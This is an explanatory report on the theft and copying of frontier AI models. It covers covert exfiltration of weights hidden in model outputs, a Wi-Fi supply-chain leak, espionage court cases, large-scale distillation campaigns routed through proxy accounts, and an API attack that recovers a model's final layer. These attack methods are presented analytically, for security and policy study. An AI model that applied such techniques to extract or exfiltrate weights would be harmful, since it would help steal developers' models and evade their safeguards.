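The estimated theft times also depend heavily on the number of accounts. With 2,000 accounts instead of 200,000, each theft would take 100 times longer, and the compressed text-only theft would take 51 years. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed detection rate does not account for the extra attention a busier thief would attract. They also leave out the computing work needed to compress the model on the victim's servers, which the company might notice.

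The layout of the servers may matter more than compression. In the scenario where users also receive half an hour of speech a day, the theft takes six days even without compression, because audio files have so much room for hidden data. But if the weights sit on a server that sends out only text, and a separate machine turns the text into speech, the theft again takes 6,000 days. The layout therefore changes the time a thousandfold, while compression changes it 32-fold.

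Brown and colleagues tested three defences that change the model's weights. The first was to train the model so that its weights have fewer regular patterns that a thief could use to compress them. This made the model only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, which would barely delay the theft.

The second defense is to keep rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. A thief can largely undo this mathematically. Brown and colleagues recovered one layer cheaply, although recovering a whole model this way seemed much harder.

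Brown and colleagues consider the third, a forensic watermark, the most promising. The company hides a code in the weights that records where and when it made that copy. Adding the code to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the code survived moderate further training. But the researchers did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it. The watermark also does not prevent theft, and the company can read it only after getting hold of the stolen weights.

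### Hardware and suppliers

Compromised equipment from a supplier could let a thief steal model weights without entering the company's network. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, demonstrated this by altering a wireless device's radio circuitry so that it leaked a model's weights within its normal Wi-Fi signals, where a nearby receiver could collect them. Over a good connection, the largest model they tried leaked within two hours.

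The models were small, mostly for recognising images, and the test device had no AI chip, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. Each Wi-Fi transmission carried one stolen byte. At that rate, stealing a 2-terabyte model would take two trillion transmissions, and a data centre has little reason to send data over Wi-Fi. The attack is a concern for companies that put small models into cameras or phones. For frontier models, it mainly illustrates why RAND wants companies to check where their hardware comes from.

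### Stealing the method instead of the model

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework from weights to algorithmic insights. It lists 44 attack vectors and defines five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker.

The case for protecting methods starts with their value. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that a language model needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms. At that rate, a rival who steals two years of improvements can do the same work with an eighth of the computing power.

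These insights are also easier to steal than weights. A company can keep the weights on a few guarded servers, but the methods are in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. An outsider may learn one from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Over the 10-megabit connection, a one-megabyte document takes less than a second to transfer, while the weights take 18.5 days. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated recruiting staff and exploiting similar human weaknesses as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs.

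The main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, giving each person only the knowledge their work requires. ISL1 and ISL2 consist mostly of precautions that many frontier companies may already take. At ISL3, a company formally classifies its information, divides its network and watches for insider threats. ISL4 and ISL5 can involve shielded rooms, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A company might reasonably protect its weights at ISL4 and its methods only at ISL2 if it thinks spies are more interested in the weights.

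However, a stolen method is harder to use than stolen weights, because the thief still needs the chips, data and people to train a model with it. A criminal group would usually prefer the weights, while a well-funded competitor or state-backed laboratory could use either well. Methods also lose their value as secrets when other researchers discover or publish them. Even so, an insider could have good reason to take documents like those in the Google trade-secrets case rather than the weights.

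### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) states that no thefts of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. It does mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

The statement still appears to hold, although later accounts are less categorical. On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story about the letters, Alper writes that few cases of stolen weights are known. This wording allows for some cases, but the story does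 not name any.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models with five main findings. One is that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Stolen weights do not appear in any of the five headings, but the report has a classified annex, so the public findings may not include everything the investigators know.

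RAND says that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had irreversibly leaked by 2024. This does not contradict Bengio and colleagues. RAND was referring to LLaMA, which Meta shared with outside researchers in early 2023 and which soon appeared online for anyone to download. It was also referring to a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Once Meta had sent copies to many people outside the company, securing its own servers could no longer protect the weights, so the LLaMA leak is not evidence that anyone can break into a well-guarded data centre.

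### Frequency and cost

RAND's examples show that attackers have used most of the methods in its catalogue, against targets including intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. However, the examples do not show how often anyone tries these methods on model weights. RAND's scores estimate whether a single attempt would work, so estimating the probability of a theft would also require the number of attempts.

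RAND replies that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts in the study also said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is a good reason not to treat the lack of confirmed thefts as proof of safety, but it isn't evidence that thefts have happened, because the public record would look the same if nobody had tried.

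Competitors may also find it easier to distill a model than to steal its weights. Alper writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies distilling their models. The copies usually perform considerably worse than the original, according to Brown and colleagues, but making them does not require a break-in. A company that can get enough of what it wants through an API has less reason to risk stealing the weights, but an intelligence service that wants the full model, without filters or monitoring, still has a motive to steal them.

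The evidence would improve if the five companies answered Khanna's letters fully, because their answers would at least give a count of the attempts they noticed. Forensic watermarks could also help confirm a theft when stolen weights appear in public, but not when a spy agency runs them privately.

Strict security also takes time away from research. According to RAND, a company at SL4 has to give up significantly more productivity and convenience than at the lower levels. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be safe unless a company cuts access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. The experts also gave widely different estimates of what the strictest measures would cost and how much they would help.

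RAND argues that companies can avoid some of this loss of productivity with better tools. Most researchers need to run or adjust a model, not copy its weights, so a well-designed interface can let them work without access to the file. This argument is convincing for weights but much less so for methods, because researchers cannot improve a training method without understanding it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more over methods than over weights.

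Every company faces the attackers that SL1 and SL2 should stop, so the case for those levels does not depend on how often spies target AI companies. SL3 is easy to justify for a frontier developer, because insiders and criminals are a familiar danger in other industries and some developers have already committed to protection against them. SL4 and SL5 are worth their cost only if a stolen model would do serious harm and a capable state is likely to want it, and the engineering studies cannot establish either condition. But some of the measures take years to put in place, so a company that expects to need them for a future model has to start on the buildings and hardware before it knows whether anyone will try to steal the model.

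## Court cases and reported spying on AI companies

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole more than 2,000 pages about the computing systems the company uses to train its models. The theft did not involve model weights. The public knows far more about this case than about any other theft from an AI developer, because what he copied and why was examined at a jury trial. The rest of the evidence consists of criminal charges that have not yet gone to trial, a lawsuit between two companies, and a few sentences of testimony from a former OpenAI board member.

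### What Ding took from Google

Ding came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019. His job gave him access to confidential information about the company's supercomputing data centres. He uploaded files from Google's network to his personal account on Google's cloud service. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors dated the first upload to 21 May 2022 and the last to 2 May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

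The documents described Google's Tensor Processing Units, which are chips it designs for machine learning, and its systems built from graphics processors. They also covered the software that lets chips communicate, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card called SmartNIC. A reader could learn a good deal from them about building a machine to train large models, but would not obtain a model.

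The chip designs may also be hard to use. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that stolen designs have limited value without access to the most advanced chip factories, the vast majority of which the Taiwanese company TSMC operates. The software for coordinating chips doesn't depend on a factory in the same way, so it may have been more useful to a start-up than the designs.

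The theft involved very little data. At about 3 kilobytes of text per page, 2,000 pages come to 6 megabytes, which takes around five seconds to send at 10 megabits per second. Diagrams and formatting would make the real files larger, but a cap on outgoing traffic would still not have stopped him.

News reports give different totals for the theft because they count different things. According to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *Software engineer charged in AI tech theft* (2024), the FBI searched Ding's home in January 2024, seized his devices and later obtained a warrant for his accounts, which held more than 500 confidential files. In 2025, prosecutors alleged more than 1,000 files. The jury had over 100 documents to consider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), and the trial evidence concerned more than 2,000 pages.

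Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* follows the prosecutors' account of how Ding pursued a second career in China while still employed by Google. Rongshu, a young technology company, offered to make him chief technology officer, and he began joining its investor meetings around December 2022. The next year he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. In November 2023 he circulated a Zhisuan document that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company. Prosecutors said that during one of his trips to promote Zhisuan, an intern used Ding's identification card to make it seem that he was at the office.

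### Why the espionage convictions fell

A grand jury first indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. The second indictment, in February 2025, sorted the material into seven categories and charged him with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*). The US Department of Justice (2025) coordinated that indictment through the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which it led with the Commerce Department.

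To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, whereas a conviction for theft of trade secrets requires no proof of a link to any government.

Ding's lawyers told the jury that prosecutors had no evidence he meant to use the documents, either for his start-up or for the Chinese government. One of them said that for months Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did". On 29 January 2026, the jury found him guilty on all fourteen counts after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

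Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions on 20 August and left his seven theft convictions in place. He saw nothing at the trial to suggest that the people Ding worked with in China had ties to the state, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In an earlier ruling reported by the business news site PYMNTS, Chhabria wrote that the government had made "an adequate showing" of Ding's intent to benefit foreign government entities. The evidence included a company memo about seeking partnerships with Chinese public universities and local governments. The two rulings are compatible because a charge can go ahead on weaker evidence than a conviction requires.

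Timing caused much of the prosecutors' difficulty. Chhabria asked what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was copying the files, but the strongest signs that he wanted to help the Chinese state came later. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level" (The Indian Express, *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company*, 2026). That application is weak proof of what he intended a year earlier. The lawyers Adams and Brown add, in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026), that even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine the proof.

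On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*, a $25,000 fine. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, but Chhabria thought this too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Each espionage count would have carried up to 15 years.

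Ding is appealing his remaining convictions, but the State Department sanctioned his business network in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the sanctions cover five Chinese entities. The sanctions add little to the evidence about whom Ding meant to help, because a government can impose them without convincing a jury.

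Older accounts of the case, including the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, are now misleading because the conviction they report no longer stands. After the verdict, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, and Toner repeated the point to the Senate in April. Both statements were correct when they were made.

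Prosecutors brought narrower charges in another Google case, and those charges have not been proven. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Indictment* (2026) accuses three people of conspiracy, obstruction, and stealing or trying to steal trade secrets (twelve counts). All twelve trade-secret counts rely on the ordinary theft law, so prosecutors can win convictions on them without linking a foreign government to the case.

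### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. The company says it used AI to identify the employee responsible, whom it dismissed and reported to the FBI. On 9 October, federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026).

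Prosecutors have charged him with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

According to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026), the complaint relies partly on camera footage and partly on computer records. Cameras repeatedly filmed Alfozan near the room, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. He had allegedly used a workplace tool to ask where the company's leaders met. Someone had also used an account associated with his spouse to ask a chatbot how to build and disguise a recorder. Prosecutors will presumably have to persuade a jury that Alfozan wrote those prompts himself.

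Senior officials described the case in much broader terms than the charge. FBI director Kash Patel spoke of an attempt to capture secrets about "super intelligence tech" and called protecting such technology a top counterintelligence priority. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, promised to protect American intellectual property from foreign threats. Clayton later cited the case in a television interview about commercial and state espionage, but Asianet Newsable noted that he did not call it state-sponsored.

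Alfozan's foreign connections have come up in court mainly in the argument over bail. Prosecutors cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, and on 19 October Judge Alex Tse ordered him held as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Prosecutors later told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The following week Tse released him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The judge said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

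At the same hearing, however, prosecutor Nick Parker said that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings. This appears to conflict with what prosecutors had said a week before. They may have found the material in the meantime, or they may distinguish having a company's secrets, as an engineer there might, from stealing them. Alfozan's lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove "illusory".

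On 25 November, the Justice Department asked the court to take Alfozan back into custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, including extensive communications with government officials. The hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His trial was scheduled for 20 January 2027, though the defence planned to seek a delay. Prosecutors argue that he has reason to leave the country. That argument does not depend on anyone in Saudi Arabia having known about the recorder, and his lawyer denies any foreign plot.

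OpenAI said in October that it had no indications of Alfozan improperly accessing or removing weights, source code or customer data. This offers reassurance about the files but little about the meetings. According to the Justice Department, people in that room often discussed research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with the government. A competitor could learn from such a conversation which training methods had worked and which had failed, without obtaining the weights.

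### Break-ins at OpenAI and Mercor

OpenAI had lost secrets of this kind before. Toner told the Senate that in 2023 an attacker got into the company's internal communication channels and took information about how it develops its technology. She sat on OpenAI's board until that year, which gives her account some weight, but she cites a July 2024 *New York Times* article by Metz as her source. Its headline, "A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too", refers to fears of future Chinese spying and does not blame China for this intrusion.

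As Toner says, such secrets often fit into a few sentences, so the attacker did not need access to the weights or hours of unnoticed copying.

The other break-in she mentions was much larger. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American AI developers. Toner thinks much of it could probably help train advanced models. Four terabytes is twice the size of the trillion-weight model in the engineering calculations, so thieves have already taken more data from an AI industry company than they would need to copy to steal that model. Mercor's systems may have been much easier to copy from than a guarded server holding model weights. But developers that buy data also depend on their suppliers' security, and they can lose valuable material without anyone breaking into their own networks.

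### When companies sue each other

Companies can sue over a suspected theft without waiting for the police. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 and expanded its complaint on 30 November, alleging that OpenAI had used at least 481 Apple trade secrets to build a consumer hardware business. The Indonesian newspaper JawaPos relays the details from *Business Insider* in *Apple Tuduh OpenAI Curi 481 Rahasia Dagang untuk Bangun Bisnis Perangkat Keras* (2026).

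Apple accuses Tang Tan, its former product design chief and now OpenAI's head of hardware, of copying the contents of his work laptop shortly before he resigned in 2024. Apple also claims that OpenAI used job interviews to extract secrets by asking candidates to give technical presentations and, in some cases, to bring physical components. OpenAI says it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets. On 27 November it countersued, accusing Apple of employment policies meant to trap staff who might want to leave. According to a headline in North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, OpenAI also claims that an employee who left for Apple took files about an unreleased device.

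Apple counted the 481 itself, after months of court-ordered examination of evidence. The disputed information includes technical files, supplier relations, production costs and employees' pay, but nothing about language models. The dispute is still relevant to AI developers because they also hire from each other, and a job interview about past projects can easily stray into a former employer's secrets.

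A company may also have commercial reasons to sue, since a lawsuit can slow a rival's product or discourage employees from leaving, even if the court eventually finds little theft. Apple's allegations therefore warrant at least as much caution as a prosecutor's.

### How far the cases resemble the theft of weights

RAND's security levels address the theft of a very large file, the model's weights. No one showed that the thief had obtained a model in any of these cases, and most defences designed for weights would have been of little use.

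| Case | What was taken, or allegedly taken | Would defences for weights have helped? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Documents on chips, networking and supercomputer software | Hardly, since he had authorised access and the files were small | Convicted of theft and appealing; acquitted of economic espionage |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Recordings of meetings | No, since nobody needs the weight servers to record a conversation | One charge; pleaded not guilty |
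| Intruder, OpenAI, 2023 | Information on development methods | Only if they also covered internal messages | Press report and Senate testimony |
| Hackers, Mercor | Four terabytes of data | Possibly, because limits on outgoing data would slow such a transfer | Senate testimony |
| Apple against OpenAI | Product designs, costs and supplier information | No, since the dispute concerns consumer devices | Civil claim, denied; countersuit |

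The cases fit the work of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on algorithmic insights much better. A recorder hidden behind a television makes shielded rooms and restrictions on staff seem reasonable, even for a software company. But five cases cannot settle whether companies guard their weights well or whether the people able to steal them also avoid getting caught.

Court records give the strongest evidence of how information was taken, because prosecutors had to produce dates, accounts and documents, and Ding's lawyers could challenge them. Ding uploaded files for almost a year, hid two outside business interests and had a colleague use his badge, and a security team could look for all three. The FBI searched his home more than 19 months after the first upload. OpenAI found the recorder about two days after prosecutors think Alfozan installed it, but another of his devices held 540 recordings,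 so the recording may have begun earlier.

Criminal cases are a poor guide to who steals most. Ding and Alfozan worked under their own names in offices with badge readers or cameras, and lived where the FBI could arrest them. A hacker employed by a foreign intelligence service has none of these disadvantages and may never be tried in the United States. Insiders are therefore prominent in the criminal cases partly because they are easier to catch. The cases also leave out every theft that nobody noticed, as do DCSA's counts of suspicious contacts.

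Courts also require more proof than intelligence agencies do. ODNI's analysts may call a foreign government's involvement "likely" at a probability of 55 percent, but Chhabria had to decide whether a reasonable jury could find it proven beyond reasonable doubt. An agency could therefore still suspect state involvement after Ding's acquittal without contradicting the judge, but it would need its own evidence because the trial produced too little to support that suspicion.

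A missing charge is harder to interpret than an acquittal, since prosecutors may leave out a foreign government because they have no evidence against it, because the evidence is secret, or because an easier charge is enough. In Alfozan's case, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence against a foreign government, which counts in his favour unless the investigation turns up something new. His trial may not settle whether one was involved, because a conviction for interception doesn't require proof of who wanted the recordings. The offence includes attempts, so prosecutors also don't have to prove that the recorder behind the television captured a secret.

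## Usage records of models copied through their own answers

Distillation lets a company copy some of a rival model's abilities without stealing its weights or eavesdropping on meetings. American AI companies and three US agencies say that Chinese developers have done this on a huge scale. Most of the public evidence comes from AI providers' usage records, which cover accounts, payments and prompts. The providers have published totals and descriptions, but not the records themselves.

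### How a student model learns from a teacher

Distillation uses a stronger model, the "teacher", to train a weaker one, the "student". A developer who wants the student to write better software collects programming tasks, perhaps tens of thousands, and may use a model to produce variations. A script sends the tasks to the teacher's API and saves the answers. The developer throws out refusals, duplicates and code that fails its tests, then fine-tunes the student on the remaining pairs of task and answer.

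How much the student can learn from each pair depends on what the API returns. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A developer who can see all these probabilities trains the student to match them, by minimising

L(match) = −Σₜ Σᵥ P(v | cₜ) log Q(v | cₜ)

P stands for the teacher's probabilities and Q for the student's. The context cₜ is the prompt plus the answer up to position t, and v stands for each entry in the vocabulary. The loss is smallest when P and Q match. If the teacher gives "big" a probability of 60 percent and "large" 35 percent, the student learns that either word is acceptable.

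Closed commercial APIs usually return only the text. The developer then has to treat each token yₜ that the teacher wrote as the right answer:

L(text) = −Σₜ log Q(yₜ | cₜ)

This is ordinary fine-tuning on examples written by the teacher. If the teacher writes "big", the student doesn't learn how likely "large" was. However, if the teacher picks its words according to its own probabilities, the loss from training on its answers averages out, over many answers, to the loss from matching its probabilities. A developer can therefore partly make up for the missing probabilities by asking more questions. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of an online textbook on training language models, traces the probability-matching method to a 2015 paper by Hinton and colleagues. It notes that people who accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models usually mean training on outputs in general.

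The teacher can do more than write examples. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers using a stronger model to remove errors from their training data or to grade the student's attempts at difficult tasks. The student then learns from the grades through reinforcement learning. Written-out reasoning is especially useful because it contains the intermediate steps as well as the result, so many American developers hide their models' reasoning.

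Distillation is not improper in itself. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI sells customers tools for doing it, and the Allen Institute for AI used it to build its open model Olmo 3. The American complaint is about who collects the answers, how they get access and how much they take.

### Recovering weights through an API

Distillation copies a model's behaviour, but a few years ago an API could also reveal some of the model's weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes how to extract them through APIs that disclosed information about token probabilities.

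The last layer of a language model multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a table of weights to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but h is much smaller. The lists of scores for different prompts therefore can't vary freely, because they are all combinations of the same h columns of weights. Someone who collects more than h lists can use standard linear algebra to find h and then reconstruct the table, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

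Carlini and colleagues recovered this layer from two small OpenAI models for less than $20, and found that h was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The attack did not expose the layers underneath, which do most of the computation, so nobody could have used it to run a stolen model. It is interesting mainly because it showed that a provider can leak weights without anyone entering its network.

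### What the companies disclosed

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting the abilities of its model Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so the three allegedly used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with requests from unrelated customers.

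MiniMax's campaign was the largest of the three, with over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot's had over 3.4 million and DeepSeek's about 150,000. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Others, of little use to an ordinary customer, asked for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, presumably to teach DeepSeek's models to steer away from such subjects.

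Anthropic says it attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax case is the most persuasive, because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training and could compare the timing with MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

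Anthropic later reported an even larger campaign. In a letter of 10 June to two US senators, it accused operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of generating 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, or around 26 a day per account. A programmer could easily make that many requests in a morning, so a provider that examines accounts one at a time may not notice anything unusual.

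On 12 February, OpenAI sent the House select committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American companies. It also accused DeepSeek of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026), which relied on Bloomberg's reading of the memo. OpenAI said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reaching its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, according to The News International. The published extracts don't give a number of exchanges to compare with Anthropic's.

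Google Threat Intelligence Group published its own findings the same day in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). CNAS notes that Google documented more than 100,000 prompts in one attempt to extract reasoning but did not explicitly identify who was behind it.

### How much text 16 million exchanges contain

Anthropic does not say how long the 16 million exchanges were, and an exchange may be anything from one line of text to a long session with a software project. If they averaged 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, they would contain 16 billion tokens in total. Pre-training takes trillions of tokens, and for a model pre-trained on 10 trillion, the exchanges would add 0.16 percent.

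This is a lot compared with the data used for fine-tuning. The RLHF Book gives approximate sizes for well-known public datasets: 10 million tokens for Stanford Alpaca (2023), 500 million for Tülu 3 (2024) and 10 billion for OpenThoughts 3 (2025). The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in early 2025.

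The assumption of 1,000 tokens may be much too low. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert works with 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is reasonable for coding, where a request can include whole files. His assumption raises every estimate by a factor of 10 to 25:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Tokens at 1,000 per exchange | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
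|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 150 million | 1.5 to 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 28.8 billion | 288 to 720 billion |

CNAS takes Lambert's total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for the first three companies and argues that, even if divided equally, each share would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". An equal share would be about 8 to 21 times as large, which is closer to one order of magnitude. More importantly, DeepSeek made less than 1 percent of the exchanges, far below an equal share. Even at 25,000 tokens each, its exchanges would contain less text than Epoch AI's estimate for R1's fine-tuning set. DeepSeek may have collected far more from other providers, which Anthropic's count would not include.

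All these figures measure traffic, and a developer may train on only a fraction of it. Filtering removes some answers, and in a long coding session the same files can pass back and forth many times. Some exchanges may not have been for distillation. According to the US agencies' advisory of September 2026, MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, which generates many exchanges about coding. Anthropic says the prompts looked different from normal use, but it hasn't explained how it separated the two.

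The totals may also be too low. Providers can count only the campaigns they detect, and they may be unable to see how customers use their models through a cloud company. Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises customers that it will not share their prompts and answers with the model's developer. A distiller who spreads requests over several such services leaves each company with a record of only some of the requests.

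### The American advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. This total is consistent with Anthropic's count, but it is too vague to use for checking the estimates above.

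The agencies describe several ways to get access. Some requests go directly to the provider's API, and others go through cloud companies or aggregators, which offer many models behind a single connection and may remove information about the user. Chinese developers also use "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that resell access and hide the customer's location. Teams buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them. If a provider blocks one route, the software switches to another.

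Providers can look for signs of this in their own records. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the main ones from the advisory:

- accounts that run day and night without the pauses of a human user
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once
- an unusual ratio between subscriptions and API usage
- groups of accounts that act in step
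- sudden changes in the data that identify a user

The agencies recommend that providers monitor prompts, accounts and networks for such patterns, share what they find with other model companies, cloud services and aggregators, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Providers might shorten the reasoning, vary the style or quietly switch the user to a weaker model, so that the collected answers are less useful as training data.

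Altering answers is the most questionable of these, because the provider acts on suspicion and does not tell the customer. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that an ordinary customer who is wrongly suspected gets worse answers and has no way of knowing. A company that runs an automated service around the clock could show several of the warning signs. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a provider first has to identify these researchers and evaluators among its heavy users.

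Beijing's role is the vaguest part of the accusation. The agencies say that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they follow the scale in ICD 203, "likely" could mean little better than an even chance. Knowing about a campaign is also different from ordering or paying for it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

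### Dates and models that do not fit

The advisory is unusual in listing the American models that each company drew on, which lets outsiders test some of its claims. The list for DeepSeek does not fit the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Every Claude, Gemini and Grok model on the list came out later, starting with Claude 3.7 in February 2025. Of the listed models, only those from OpenAI's GPT-4 family could have contributed to the original R1.

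Later versions of R1 and V3 are the most likely explanation. DeepSeek kept both names, updating R1 in May 2025 and releasing new versions of V3 during the rest of the year. Those versions could have learned from any model on the list. But the period the agencies give still doesn't fit. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were released in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so DeepSeek could not have distilled them by the middle of the year. The agencies probably combined evidence from a longer period under one heading.

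That would be a drafting error and does not mean that the campaign never happened, but it obscures an important point. R1 alarmed American investors because DeepSeek seemed to have matched leading models for very little money. The agencies call the published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but they give no corrected figure. For the version of R1 that caused the alarm, their list supports at most some use of GPT-4 models and does not show how much.

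Moonshot's list has other problems. It has 18 entries, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and "Nano Banana" are two names for the same Google model. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a frontier developer in 2025 would have gained little from its answers. The strangest entry is gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 for anyone to download and use commercially. Moonshot could run that model on its own computers without an account or a proxy. The agencies may have listed every American model that turned up in Moonshot's work. If so, a model's appearance on the list is not evidence of unauthorised access.

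### What outsiders can and cannot check

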